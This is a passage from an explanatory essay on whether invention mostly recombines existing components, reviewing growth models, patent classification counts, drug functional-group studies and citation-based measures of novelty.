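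The comparison with chess also fits poorly with the model's mathematics. Jones draws the productivity of each recipe independently, so two twenty-ingredient recipes that share nineteen ingredients are no more likely to be similarly productive than two that share none. But a grandmaster can dismiss a move because similar moves have gone badly before. If the value of one recipe gave no information about any other, experience would not help researchers sort them, and they would need some direct signal about each one. Jones mentions correlation between similar recipes as a useful extension and thinks his result would probably survive if the correlation weakened quickly as recipes became less alike. Stronger correlation would make it more believable that researchers can sort recipes with little effort, but it would also make independent draws a worse description of their search.

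### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a different picture of combination while thinking about chemistry and the origin of life. He used the term *adjacent possible* for the set of things one step away from what already exists. For a mixture of molecules, this set consists of the new molecules that a single reaction among them could produce. Each new molecule that forms can take part in further reactions, so the adjacent possible changes and usually grows. In technology, a step means modifying an existing object or combining several.

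The TAP equation (for "theory of the adjacent possible") puts this into numbers. If there are *M* kinds of goods now, a simple version gives the number in the next period as

*M* + α₁*M* + α₂*M*(*M* − 1)/2 + α₃*M*(*M* − 1)(*M* − 2)/6 + …

The second term covers modifications of single goods, and the later ones cover pairs, triples and so on. Each α is the chance that an attempt of that kind yields something new, and it falls as the number of goods involved rises. Suppose it is one in a hundred for a single good, one in ten thousand for a pair, one in a million for a triple, and so on. The expected gain per period is 1.01^*M* − 1. With 10 goods that is about a tenth of a good, so people wait about ten periods for the next novelty. With 100 goods it is 1.7, and with 1,000 it is about 21,000.

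Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), including Kauffman, used a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that the same process has been at work for at least 200,000 years and was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, they claim that an industrial revolution had to happen somewhere at some time, but not necessarily in eighteenth-century Britain.

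That certainty comes from how the equation treats failed combinations. In Weitzman's model researchers test each pair once, so a low success rate can stop the process. In the TAP equation every combination can succeed in any period, even if it has already failed many times, so the number of goods keeps rising until it explodes. The date of the takeoff depends on the α values, which nobody has measured for the Stone Age. The equation's curve, which is flat for a long time and then rises steeply, fits the long history of income well, but so do the curves of many other models. It fits the past hundred years much worse, because income per person in rich countries has grown fairly steadily and the equation has no research costs to slow growth.

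*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Francesca Tria and colleagues, 2014) models the adjacent possible with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn, so drawing one new colour makes it possible to draw others. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after *t* draws grows roughly as *t*^(ν/ρ). For example, if ν is 1 and ρ is 2, a hundred times as many draws give about ten times as many colours.

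Tria and colleagues found similar curves in the words of books, edits to Wikipedia, songs people played online and tags they gave to web pages. These data show that novelties become rarer in a regular way and tend to arrive in clusters. They are weak evidence about discovery, because a listener's first encounter with a famous song can count as a novelty. Nothing in the urn combines with anything else, although writers on recombination often cite the adjacent possible. A new colour appears when an earlier one triggers it, so the model describes how new components arrive better than it describes how old ones recombine.

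### Assumptions about components, knowledge and cost

| Model | Where components come from | Who knows which combinations are good | What a test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer's count | A fixed list | Left open | Left open |
| Weitzman | Successful pairs | Nobody before the test | Money; more spending raises the chance of success |
| Kortum | No components, only draws | Nobody before the draw | One researcher's time |
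| Jones | Researchers add them; recipes can become ingredients | Researchers, once they have processed the ingredients | Effort for each ingredient, nothing for each further recipe |
| TAP equation | Successful combinations and modifications | Nobody; people notice what works | Nothing |
| Tria's urn | The first draw of a colour adds new ones | Nobody; colours have no value | Nothing |

Every entry in this table is an assumption. The economists and physicists chose rules that were simple enough to solve and gave a plausible path of growth. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it means that a good fit to past growth provides little support for any single rule. Weitzman's and Jones's models both produce steady growth, for instance, but testing combinations is the bottleneck only in Weitzman's. Cheaper testing would speed up growth in his model and do nothing in Jones's, where testing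 is free. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, who allow for AI in the search, assume that researchers get worse at searching as the number of combinations grows, and so predict that growth will slow.

Most of these models also leave out learning from earlier successes, which the third premise of the argument about AI relies on. This learning is central to Clancy (2018), *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*. In his account, researchers choose their next combinations based on which components have worked well together. This makes their search more efficient, but they can use up the good combinations it helps them find. To replenish the supply, somebody has to connect components that nobody has successfully connected before, and past successes are a less direct guide to doing that.

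## Counting new combinations and new components in patents

Economists can use patents to count new combinations, which growth models can only assume. The US patent office labels every patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and its records begin in 1790. The records omit most combinations that failed, so economists cannot calculate a success rate from them, but they show how often a patented invention introduced a new combination or a new component.

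### How examiners assign codes

A patent's claims set out what other people may not make, use or sell without permission. An examiner chooses one code to match the most important claim and can add any number of others. Each code consists of a class and a subclass. In 505/160, for example, 505 is the class for superconductor technology, and 160 is the subclass for using superconductors above 30 kelvin (about −243 °C) in measuring or testing. The roughly 161,000 codes that Youn and colleagues studied belong to 474 classes.

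A patent's codes cover only what is new in the invention, so they are not a list of its parts. A patent on a better way to wind a lamp filament might get codes only for filaments, although the lamp also needs glass and electricity.

If no existing code fits an invention, the office can create one. It then goes back through older patents and adds the new code wherever it fits.

### Five patents and eight million

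Youn and colleagues explain their method with five imaginary patents, using letters for codes.

| Patent | Year | Codes | Codes not seen before | Counts as a new combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | A, B | B | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | A, B | None | No |
| 4 | 2 | C, D, E | C, D, E | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | E | None | Yes |

The five patents contain five codes and four combinations in total, and patent 3 is a refinement. None of the four new combinations joins components that already existed, because patents 1, 2 and 4 each introduce a code and patent 5 has only one code. A "new combination" in this count is therefore a broader category than a recombination.

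Of the patents granted from 1790 to 2010, 77% have at least two technology codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, compared with about 12% of recent ones. About 60% of new patents introduce a new combination of codes, and the other 40% reuse an old one. The number of codes grew in step with the number of patents until about 1870, after which its growth slowed sharply. About 150,000 of the 161,000 codes were already in use by the late nineteenth century. Youn and colleagues conclude that existing technologies supply almost all the material for invention.

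The flaw in the five-patent example matters little in the real data. Each of the roughly 161,000 codes has only one first patent, so at most that many patents introduced a new code. The office issued utility patent number 8,000,000 in 2011, and 60% of 8 million is 4.8 million new combinations. At most about 3% of those contain a new code, and combinations of a single code make up at most another 3% or so. More than 90% therefore join codes already in use, at least as the office now dates them.

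Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, used the same codes to distinguish four sources of novelty, ranging from refining existing technologies, through combining existing and new ones, to *origination*, the creation of a technology from scratch. They found that origination is rare. The arithmetic above implies that at most about 2% of patents introduced a new code, whether alone or alongside older ones.

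### How steady the 60% is

Strumsky and Lobo also found that reuse of existing technologies has been rising and recently overtook recombination as the source of most new inventions. This is hard to reconcile with the constant 60% of new combinations that Youn and colleagues reported, in a study Strumsky and Lobo also worked on. The most likely explanation is that the two studies define novelty differently. Youn and colleagues count a set of codes as new if no earlier patent has exactly that set, so adding one familiar code to a familiar group makes a new combination. *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact* (2015) points out that some new combinations are more novel than others.

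An exact set of codes is also less likely to recur when patents have more codes. Ten codes can form 45 different pairs and 210 different sets of four. The average number of codes per patent has risen for two centuries, which by itself should raise the share of new combinations. The share could therefore stay constant even if the combinations were becoming less unusual.

The share may not have been constant either. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, in *Inventing modern invention*, digitised 1.6 million older patents and found a surge in new combinations between about 1920 and 1950. When combinations were counted by full code, the share that were new varied between roughly 45% and 80%. Youn and colleagues fitted a straight line to running totals, and more than half of the patents date from after 1980, so a surge before 1950 would hardly change the line.

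Hartog and colleagues link the surge to a change in who invented. By the 1940s, engineers were 0.7% of the American labour force but 25% of inventors, and teams in firms and industrial laboratories were more likely than other teams to produce new combinations. That advantage weakened after 1950 and later reversed for combinations of broad classes. If Hartog and colleagues are right, the number of new combinations depends on how people organise research as well as on which components exist.

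### Whether good combinations are running out

Inventors have used only a small part of the 13 billion possible pairs of codes. A patent with five codes contains ten pairs, so even if 8 million patents had each added ten new pairs, the total would be only 80 million, or 0.6% of those possible. There are also some 700 trillion possible sets of three codes. However, the number of unused combinations depends on what is counted as a component.

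| Unit | Number of units | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Main class | 474 | About 112,000 |
| Classification used by Clancy | 13,517 | About 91 million |
| Full technology code | About 161,000 | About 13 billion |

When Hartog and colleagues counted by main class instead of full code, the share of new combinations was about 10% at most. By that measure, inventors usually combine fields that others have combined before. Main classes form only 112,000 possible pairs, so eight million patents could cover each pair many times.

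Forty percent of patents repeat an earlier combination, which would almost never happen if inventors chose combinations at random. Clancy (2015), in *Combinatorial Innovation and Research Strategies*, works out the best strategy for researchers who learn from past results, which is to divide their effort between the ideas that look most promising and experiments that will teach them more.

In *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, Clancy (2018) then looked for signs of this learning in more than eighty years of patents. He followed 10,000 sets of three components. After patenting in a set went up, patents that shared two of the three components became more common, as we would expect if inventors learn from a success. Patents with the same three components became less common, as we would expect if inventors use up the best ideas. Learning had the larger effect. Rising demand could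 also lead to more patents on related technologies, but Clancy argued that it did not explain his results, using records of which patents owners paid to renew.

This is some support for the premise that past combinations contain information about untried ones, but it covers only close neighbours and what people chose to patent.

Clancy's other study of patents, which covers 1926 to 2009, found that patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections between components since the 1950s, and that the number of fields in which inventors can use those connections stopped growing in the 1980s. Clancy also estimates that the number of later applications each patent leads to has trended downward since the 1940s. These trends fit his account, in which the supply of good combinations runs low without novel connections between components.

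### Codes that are younger than their patents

All these counts rely on codes that the patent office has revised and applied to older patents. This helps examiners, who have to find every earlier invention of the same kind. It also dates a technology by its earliest known example instead of the year someone named it. But it can give a misleading picture of when new components appeared.

Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, compared two ways of dating the main patent classes. When they applied the 2015 classification to all patents, most classes seemed to appear in the nineteenth century and few afterwards, much as Youn and colleagues had found for codes. When they went back to old manuals and reports, they found that the patent office had added classes fairly steadily, at about two and a half a year. The office dates the creation of every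 class in use in 2015 to after 1899.

One reason for the difference is that the patent office classified inventions mainly by industry in the nineteenth century and later by function. Devices for cooling milk and beer were first classified separately, then together under heat exchange. One subclass for dispensing liquids contains both a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. A category this general will often fit some very old patent, and a count based on the current system then dates the category to that patent.

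In the old manuals, new classes still became rarer relative to patents, but without the sharp nineteenth-century break. Lafond and Kim's estimates imply that a tenfold increase in patents came with only about 2.4 times as many classes. They studied only main classes, because historical lists of subclasses are hard to collect, so it is still unknown how much of the slowdown in the 161,000 full codes comes from backdating.

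The gap between a class and its earliest patent can be long.

| Class | Year established | Oldest patent found in it | Patents older than the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 1997 | 1845 | 6,240 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1998 | 1963 | 1,270 |
| Combinatorial chemistry | 2007 | 1974 | 1,090 |

The 1963 patent is for an "adaptive neuron", an early relative of today's artificial neural networks, and the office had first classified it under electrical communications. The office created the class for combinatorial chemistry (making and testing large collections of related compounds) after many patents on the subject had come in. It split other classes because they had become too large to search, or because it wanted to divide the work among examiners. A new class is therefore often a sign that a field has grown, sometimes decades after it began. A new component that never leads to a large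 field may never get its own class.

For the same reason, counts of new components in recent decades are probably too low, since some of the codes that will describe them don't exist yet. Similarly, Peter Persoon, who studies how patents move between categories, says in the Oxford Martin School's *Can reorganising old ideas help us invent faster?* (2026) that a technology can appear to be in decline when it isn't, because recent patents have had less time to enter all the categories where they may eventually belong.

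The US office has since moved to the Cooperative Patent Classification, which is more detailed and shared with the European Patent Office. *Sources of inventive novelty* compared the two systems and found much the same pattern in both, with previously unseen technologies "very rare". This suggests that the pattern is not specific to the old American categories. The comparison does not resolve the backdating problem, however, because the newer system has it too. According to *The evolving boundary of green technology* (2025), classes newly added to that system have an especially high rate of reclassification.

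Patents that change class also tend to be more influential, so the codes are less stable for the inventions that matter most to later inventors. Of the patents granted in 1976, 40% were in a different main class by 2015. Among all patents since 1976, Lafond and Kim found that those that had changed class averaged 24 citations, compared with 10 for the rest. Age explains part of this gap, since older patents have had more time both to change class and to collect citations, but a gap remained between patents that started in the same class in the same year.

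### How a new phenomenon would appear in the record

A newly discovered phenomenon can enter the patent record only indirectly, because American law does not allow patents on natural phenomena. Roentgen took out no patent on X-rays, but other people patented tubes and machines that produced them. Much of science never enters the record, including most mathematics, astronomy and theoretical physics. Patent counts therefore provide evidence about inventions, but little about how often scientific discoveries are recombinations.

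A tally of new components and new combinations doesn't show how many later inventions depend on a single discovery. The code for superconductors above 30 kelvin is an example. Until 1986, no one had seen superconductivity above about 23 kelvin. That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM, reported signs of it at around 35 kelvin in a ceramic, and they won a Nobel Prize for this in 1987. Their discovery adds only code 505/160 and a few related codes to the tally of new components. Every later device that joins one of those codes with another existing code in a new way is correctly counted as a recombination, though all of these devices depend on that discovery.

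Until the patent office creates a code for something new, examiners have to describe it with existing codes. The European Patent Office's guide *Combinational inventions* therefore recommends looking for unusual combinations of codes to spot trends that don't yet have their own code. This means the same invention can count as a recombination when the office grants the patent and as the source of a new component thirty years later.

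A patent for a famous breakthrough can look ordinary when judged by its codes. The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms, has 24 codes, 20 of them from a single class. Youn and colleagues call a combination "narrow" when all of a patent's codes share a class, and this patent comes close. This may be because biotechnology later grew so much that the patent office divided it very finely, which would give a patent from the start of the field many closely related codes.

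Measures based on patent text avoid some of these problems, because the text of an old patent stays the same when the classification changes. A program can date a term by the first patent that contains it, without waiting for the patent office to create a code. But inventors sometimes give an existing thing a new name, or reuse an existing name for something new. A search for "neural network", for example, could miss the adaptive neuron of 1963.

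Jones used other researchers' count of breakthrough patents, which was based on the patents' text. A patent counted as a breakthrough if its wording was unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. The count rose steeply over a century in which the current codes show very few new components. But a striking recombination could meet that test as easily as a new component could, so we can't tell from the rise which of the two became more common.

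## Breaking drugs down into chemical parts

Drugs are easier to compare across decades than patents, because a molecule's structure stays the same while patent codes keep changing. In *Innovation through Recombination*, the Yale economist Songyuan Teng (2025) used this stability to measure how often new drugs recombine old parts. The parts are *functional groups*, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule reacts and what it does in the body. Paracetamol, for example, has a hydroxyl group and an amide group, both attached to a ring of six carbon atoms.

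### How a program finds functional groups

Older programs searched molecules for groups on a fixed list, so they could never have found a group that nobody had listed. Ertl (2017), in *An algorithm to identify functional groups in organic molecules*, published a method that needs no list, and Teng used a version of it. For paracetamol, it works like this:

1. Mark every atom that is not carbon or hydrogen. Paracetamol has one nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms.
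2. Mark the carbon atoms that are likely to react, mainly those with a double or triple bond outside a benzene-like ring. Paracetamol has one, which shares a double bond with an oxygen atom.
3. Join marked atoms that are next to each other. The nitrogen, the marked carbon and its oxygen become the amide group. The other oxygen stands alone and is the hydroxyl group.
4. Note what kind of carbon each group is attached to.

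The rest of the molecule is its carbon backbone, which Teng leaves out of the comparison.

Because of the third step, a group that counts as new can itself be a combination. Suppose earlier drugs had contained the nitrogen part of an amide and the carbon–oxygen part, but never side by side. The first drug with an amide would then count as having a new functional group, although chemists had only joined two old ones. Teng suggests that firms may discover some new groups this way.

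The number of groups also depends on details of the software. *Functional group and diversity analysis of BIOFACQUIM* describes a final step in Ertl's method that keeps details of the surrounding atoms only for certain common groups. The version Teng followed omits this step, which probably makes more groups count as distinct. *ErtlFunctionalGroupsFinder*, which presents another version, notes that the rule for recognising benzene-like rings affects which groups the program detects.

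### Recombinations among anti-allergic drugs

Teng applied the method to 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms developed between 1990 and 2010. Most were patented candidates that never reached the market. The drugs contained 1,044 different functional groups, and each drug had just under five on average. These groups could form about 10 trillion different sets of five.

In this count, a drug has a new component if it contains a functional group that no earlier drug in the data had. It is a recombination if all its groups appeared in earlier drugs but the firm that developed it had never combined them in one drug. If the firm had combined them before, the drug is a refinement.

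By these rules, 79% of the drugs were recombinations, 13% had a new functional group, and the remaining 8% were refinements. The share of recombinations rose from 68% in 1990 to 82% in 2010, while the share with a new functional group fell from 20% to 8%.

The 79% is high partly because Teng compares each drug only with earlier drugs from the same firm. If a firm copies a rival's combination for the first time, the copy counts as a recombination. When Teng compared each drug with all earlier drugs on the market, the share fell to 65%, so about one new drug in seven repeated a combination that only other firms had used. The 65% figure is the better match for the patent counts, which compare each patent with all earlier ones.

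The 13% figure has a different problem, because "new" means new to anti-allergic drugs. Teng illustrates the rules with a hypothetical in which only two earlier drugs exist. A 1985 drug then counts as novel because it contains a hydroxamic acid group, although chemists had known hydroxamic acids since the nineteenth century. If an AI model were trained on the whole chemical literature, its training data would probably include many of the groups that count as new here.

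The decline in new groups may be smaller than it looks. The database has few drugs from before 1985, so some old groups would have seemed new when they appeared in the early 1990s. But the average number of groups per drug rose from 4.3 in the early 1990s to 5.4 in the late 2000s, which gave later drugs more chances to include a new one.

These numbers come from one therapeutic area, which Teng chose partly because its molecules are simple. They also cover only small molecules and so leave out antibodies and vaccines, which are much larger. In late 2025, Teng still listed the study as a working paper, so it had not yet been through a journal's peer review.

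### What a new group is worth

Teng compared the value of the drugs using an estimate of how much each patent on them added to the firm's stock-market value and the number of later patents that cite it. The different kinds of drugs had similar values among those that never entered clinical trials, but their values differed greatly among those that did.

| Kind of drug | Share of all new drugs | Patent value compared with a refinement | Citations compared with a refinement |
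|---|---|---|---|
| New functional group | 13% | 183% higher | 290% higher |
| Recombination that includes another firm's group | 44% | 95% higher | 197% higher |
| Recombination of the firm's own groups | 35% | 73% higher | 123% higher |
| Refinement | 8% | – | – |

The 183% compares new components with refinements, so it overstates their advantage over recombinations. Patents on drugs with a new group were worth about 63% more than patents on recombinations of the firm's own groups, and about 45% more than patents on drugs that borrowed a group from another firm. Even these differences are uncertain. On Teng's logarithmic scale, the extra premium for drugs in trials was 1.02 for new groups and 0.74 for borrowed ones, with standard errors of 0.36 and 0.25. On a third measure, which scores how much a patent's text resembles later patents rather than earlier ones, the two kinds did equally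 well.

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the share of value that comes from recombinations, which we could not get from the patent counts. If all four kinds of drug entered trials equally often and had equally many patents, recombinations would account for about 77% of the patent value and drugs with new groups for about 19%. That supports the premise that most valuable discoveries are recombinations, at least for this unit and this kind of drug. But an average can mislead when a few drugs hold much of the value. We also give a new group no credit for later drugs from other firms that reuse it.

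### Risk and structural novelty

Comparing only the drugs that entered trials leaves out the chance of failure. Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2022), in *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, studied both risk and reward, using a different measure of novelty. They split each molecule into many small fragments and calculated the Tanimoto similarity of each pair of molecules:

fragments in both molecules ÷ fragments in either molecule.

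If two molecules have 50 fragments each and share 45, they have 55 distinct fragments between them, so their similarity score is 45/55, or 0.82. Zocor and Mevacor, two early statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), also score 0.82. A drug counts as novel if its score is low even against the most similar earlier candidate that had reached trials.

Krieger and colleagues compared drugs that entered development in the same quarter for the same disease. Drugs that were one standard deviation more novel were 24% less likely to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About one candidate in ten wins approval, so for an average drug the chance would fall from 10% to about 7.6%. The more novel drugs also had patents worth about 10% more and 8% to 18% more citations. The patent value should already account for the risk, since investors know that most candidates fail.

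This premium is for unfamiliar structures, which need not contain new components. A drug made entirely of old functional groups can count as novel if its backbone is unusual. The same is true in work by Wills and Alan Lipkus, who judge novelty by a molecule's shape. According to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development, they found that "pioneer" drugs were more than 2.5 times as likely to receive the FDA's breakthrough designation.

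Krieger and colleagues also found that the number of novel drugs firms develop depends on the income they expect. When the US government extended Medicare, its health insurance for the elderly, to prescription drugs, the firms that could expect much more income than others developed more novel drugs, including drugs for children, but not more close copies of existing ones. A high share of recombinations may therefore partly reflect firms' caution, not only how many good new components there are to find.

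*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) describes a similar trade-off for academic scientists. Foster and colleagues built a network of chemicals from 6.4 million biomedical abstracts, linking any two that appeared in the same abstract. A paper could introduce a new chemical, connect two known ones for the first time, or return to an existing link. The riskier kinds of innovation were rare. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but the researchers judged that this did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. They had to infer that risk, because failed projects leave no abstract.

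### A model without recombination

Teng also built a growth model and fitted it to the drug data. Firms in the model can search for a functional group that is new to them or recombine the groups they already have. Each new product replaces an old one and improves on it by a fixed proportion, so growth depends on how many products firms replace each year.

When a firm finds a group that is new to it, the chance that no other firm has already used that group is (1 + *I*)^(−6), where *I* is an index of how many groups the whole industry has found. The chance is about 29% at the start, when *I* is 0.23, and below 2% by the time *I* reaches 1.

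Teng then made recombination impossible in the model. The replacement rate immediately fell from 9.3% to 1.7% a year, and in the long run it fell to zero. These are model results, and nobody has observed an economy without recombination.

Both results follow from what went into the model. Recombinations make up about 80% of its new products, and every product adds equally to growth, so removing them removes about 80% of growth. The fall to zero comes from the assumption that new groups become ever harder to find. The model puts no such limit on combinations, because a firm's cost of finding the next one depends on how many groups it has, not on how many combinations it has used. Clancy's patent studies suggest that inventors use up good combinations. If the model included that, growth might fade even with recombination.

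In the model, removing only the recombination of a firm's own groups cuts growth by 30%. This is less than the 37% of replacements that such drugs account for, because products then last longer before a rival replaces them, which makes other kinds of research more profitable. That adjustment is less mechanical than the 80% figure, but it also depends on the model's assumptions about costs and profits.

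### One drug divided four ways

In the network that Foster and colleagues built, the components are whole chemicals, so a drug that Teng counts as a recombination would be a new component when it first appeared in an abstract. The answer changes again with other units, as it does for omeprazole (Prilosec in the United States), a drug for stomach acid that went on sale in 1988. Two such units are the *scaffold*, which is the rings of a molecule and the chains that join them, and the *biological target*, which is the part of the body's chemistry that the drug acts on.

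| Unit | Components of omeprazole | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and sulphur | Refinement, because penicillin has the same five elements |
| Functional groups | A sulphoxide, two ethers and several nitrogen atoms in rings | Recombination, because older drugs had each of these but apparently not all together |
| Scaffold | Two ring systems joined by a short chain | New component among marketed drugs, but a refinement if the record includes timoprazole, an experimental compound from the 1970s |
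| Biological target | The pump that releases acid into the stomach | New component, because no earlier marketed drug worked by blocking this pump |

The table is based only on whether each component is present, as in Teng. If the arrangement of the atoms also counted, omeprazole would be a recombination of atoms.

Two drugs can also have the same target but different structures. The statins Crestor and Lipitor have quite different structures, as Krieger and colleagues point out, but both block the same enzyme. Judged by target, the later of the two is a refinement. Nexium, by contrast, is a refinement of Prilosec in all four rows, since it consists of one of the two mirror-image forms in Prilosec.

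The choice of unit can determine the share of recombinations in advance. A molecule normally has one scaffold, and many drugs have one main target. A drug with only one component can be new or a repeat, but not a recombination. At the level of atoms, nearly all drugs use a few familiar sets of elements, so nearly all are refinements. Recombinations can dominate only if the unit is small enough for each drug to contain several but varied enough for new sets to keep appearing, as functional groups are.

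Functional groups are also a reasonable unit for chemists, who often keep a molecule's core and swap the groups attached to it. But they aren't enough to predict what a drug will do. The Swedish chemists who developed omeprazole were testing related compounds for their effect on stomach acid before anyone knew that these worked by blocking the proton pump. Listing every functional group in the compounds would not have told them that.

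## Unusual combinations of references in scientific papers

A scientific paper has no equivalent of a drug's functional groups, so researchers usually count its components using its reference list, treating each cited journal as an area of knowledge that the paper draws on. If papers rarely cite two journals together, citing both counts as an unusual combination. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) applied this measure to 17.9 million papers and found that those with a few unusual pairs among mostly ordinary ones were nearly twice as likely as average to be highly cited. Ke and colleagues write that studies of this kind agree that new combinations of existing knowledge result in breakthroughs, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

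### From a reference list to a score

Uzzi and colleagues illustrate their method with a 1980 chemistry paper on making five compounds found in cannabis. The paper cites eleven journal articles and a thesis. They leave out the thesis because their database covers only journals, and they pair each article with every other, which gives 55 pairs. They then replace each article with the journal that published it. Three of the articles appeared in *Tetrahedron* and two in *Experientia*, so that pair of journals occurs six times. They do the same for every other paper published in 1980 and add up the counts to get a total for each pair of journals in that year.

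These totals do not show which pairs are unusual, because heavily cited journals often appear together by chance. *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* appeared together 454 times in 1980, more than the about 256 times expected by chance. The *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Life Sciences* appeared together 469 times, far fewer than the about 3,147 expected.

To estimate how often pairs of journals would be cited together by chance, Uzzi and colleagues shuffled the whole network of 302 million citations. If one 1980 paper cited a 1976 article on cannabis and another 1980 paper cited a 1976 article on glaciers, their program could swap the two, so that each paper cited the other's article. It made a swap only if the two citing papers were from the same year and the two cited articles were too. After many swaps, every paper still had as many references as before, and every article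 had as many citations from each year, but subject matter no longer affected which articles a paper cited. The researchers made ten of these random networks and counted the journal pairs in each.

The score for a pair of journals is a z-score:

*z* = (observed count − average count in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation of the random counts.

If a pair occurs 4 times, and the random networks give an average of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the score is (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A pair with a score below zero is *atypical*, meaning it occurs less often than expected by chance. The pair *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia* scored 21.55 in 1980, and the pair *Tetrahedron* and *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

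Each paper therefore has a list of scores, which Uzzi and colleagues summarise with two numbers. The median measures conventionality, and a paper counts as highly conventional if its median is in the upper half of the medians of all papers. The 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of the paper's pairs fall below, measures novelty. A paper counts as highly novel if this score is below zero, which means that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are atypical.

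### Hit rates and shares of hits

Papers made up mostly of atypical pairs are rare. In the 1990s, only 2.67% of papers had a median score below zero. Papers with a smaller share of atypical pairs were much more common, and about 41% of papers counted as highly novel.

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures for 1990 to 2000.

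| Conventionality | Novelty | Share of papers | Hit rate | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6.7% | 9.11% | 12% |
| High | Low | 44% | 5.82% | 51% |
| Low | High | 26% | 5.33% | 28% |
| Low | Low | 23% | 2.05% | 9% |

(The two groups with high novelty add up to about 33% of papers, not 41%, and the study does not explain the difference.)

The famous result is the 9.11% hit rate in the first row, but this group is small. Out of 100,000 papers, about 6,700 would belong to it, and about 610 of those would be hits. The second group would have 44,000 papers and about 2,560 hits. Papers in the first group have the best chance of becoming hits, but they make up only about one hit in eight. All papers with high novelty together make up about 40% of hits, and the other 60% are papers whose pairs of references are nearly all ordinary. When Uzzi and colleagues defined hits as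 the top 1% of papers, the first group's hit rate was also about twice the average, which would give it a similar share of hits, roughly 13%.

The table also shows that familiar knowledge matters. Papers with high conventionality and low novelty had a slightly higher hit rate than papers with low conventionality and high novelty. The hit rate was highest for papers between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, whether or not they had high novelty. Papers by three or more authors had high novelty more often than single-author papers (49.7% against 36.1%) and were no less conventional.

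Ke and colleagues repeated the analysis on almost 38 million papers from a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s, the four groups were almost exactly the same size as before, and the first group again had the highest hit rate, though it was 7.85% rather than 9.11%. The association held in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, with the first group always ahead, but it weakened as that group's hit rate fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s.

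### Pairs that nobody had cited before

An atypical pair of journals is cited together less often than chance would predict, but thousands of earlier papers may still have cited both. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan used a stricter test in *Bias against Novelty in Science* (working paper 2016, published in *Research Policy* 2017). They examined all research articles from 2001 in the Web of Science, as Uzzi and colleagues had used, and counted a pair as new only if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both journals. They also left out the less-cited half of all journals and required a later paper to cite the pair within three years. This last requirement makes novelty depend slightly on later success, but they report similar results without it.

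They also gave more weight to pairs that were harder to make, judging this by which other journals each one usually appears with. Suppose that papers have cited journal 1 together with three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and have cited journal 2 with the same three journals 6, 2 and 3 times. The *cosine similarity* of the two records is

(3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) ÷ (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 ÷ 40.8 = 0.81.

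The difficulty of the pair is 1 minus this number, or 0.19. It would be 1 if the two journals had no companions in common. A paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of its new pairs.

By this test, 89% of papers had no novelty, and most of the rest had a single new pair. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. They followed citations for 14 years and adjusted for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration. Highly novel papers had about 12% more citations on average than papers with no new pairs, but their citation counts also varied more. Their odds of being in the top 10% and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were both 17% higher. Their odds of being in the top 1% were 40% higher, which would raise a chance of 1% to about 1.4%.

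In the first two years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, but from the fourth year they were more likely to be. Their odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields were 62% higher, but they had no significant advantage in their own field. They also appeared in journals with lower impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article) than comparable papers did.

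The delay matters for the third premise of the argument about AI, that a model can learn the value of new combinations from how past ones turned out. If the training data measured value by citations in the first two years, the model would learn to undervalue the papers that do best in the long run.

### Differences between fields

Uzzi and colleagues built their random networks without regard to subject matter, so an article on quantum physics can replace one on entomology from the same year. Real authors mostly cite their own field, so ordinary pairs of journals have very high scores compared with these networks, and half of all papers in the 1990s had a median score above 99.5.

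The scores also depend on how many citations a field produces. For many random counts, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, so a pair that occurs twice as often as expected would score about 3 if the expected count is 10, but about 32 if it is 1,000. The median score of a typical paper rose from 69 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s, but part of that rise could be due to growth in the literature rather than scientists becoming more conventional.

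A large field with many citations can therefore have both high conventionality scores and many hits, because the main analysis defined hits across all fields together. Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans (2014) redid the analysis with another database and a different statistic, and similarly argued that differences between disciplines and between individual journals confound the result. Ke and colleagues list this study among those that validated the method. Both descriptions can be right, because a pattern can reappear in new data even if differences between fields explain part of its size.

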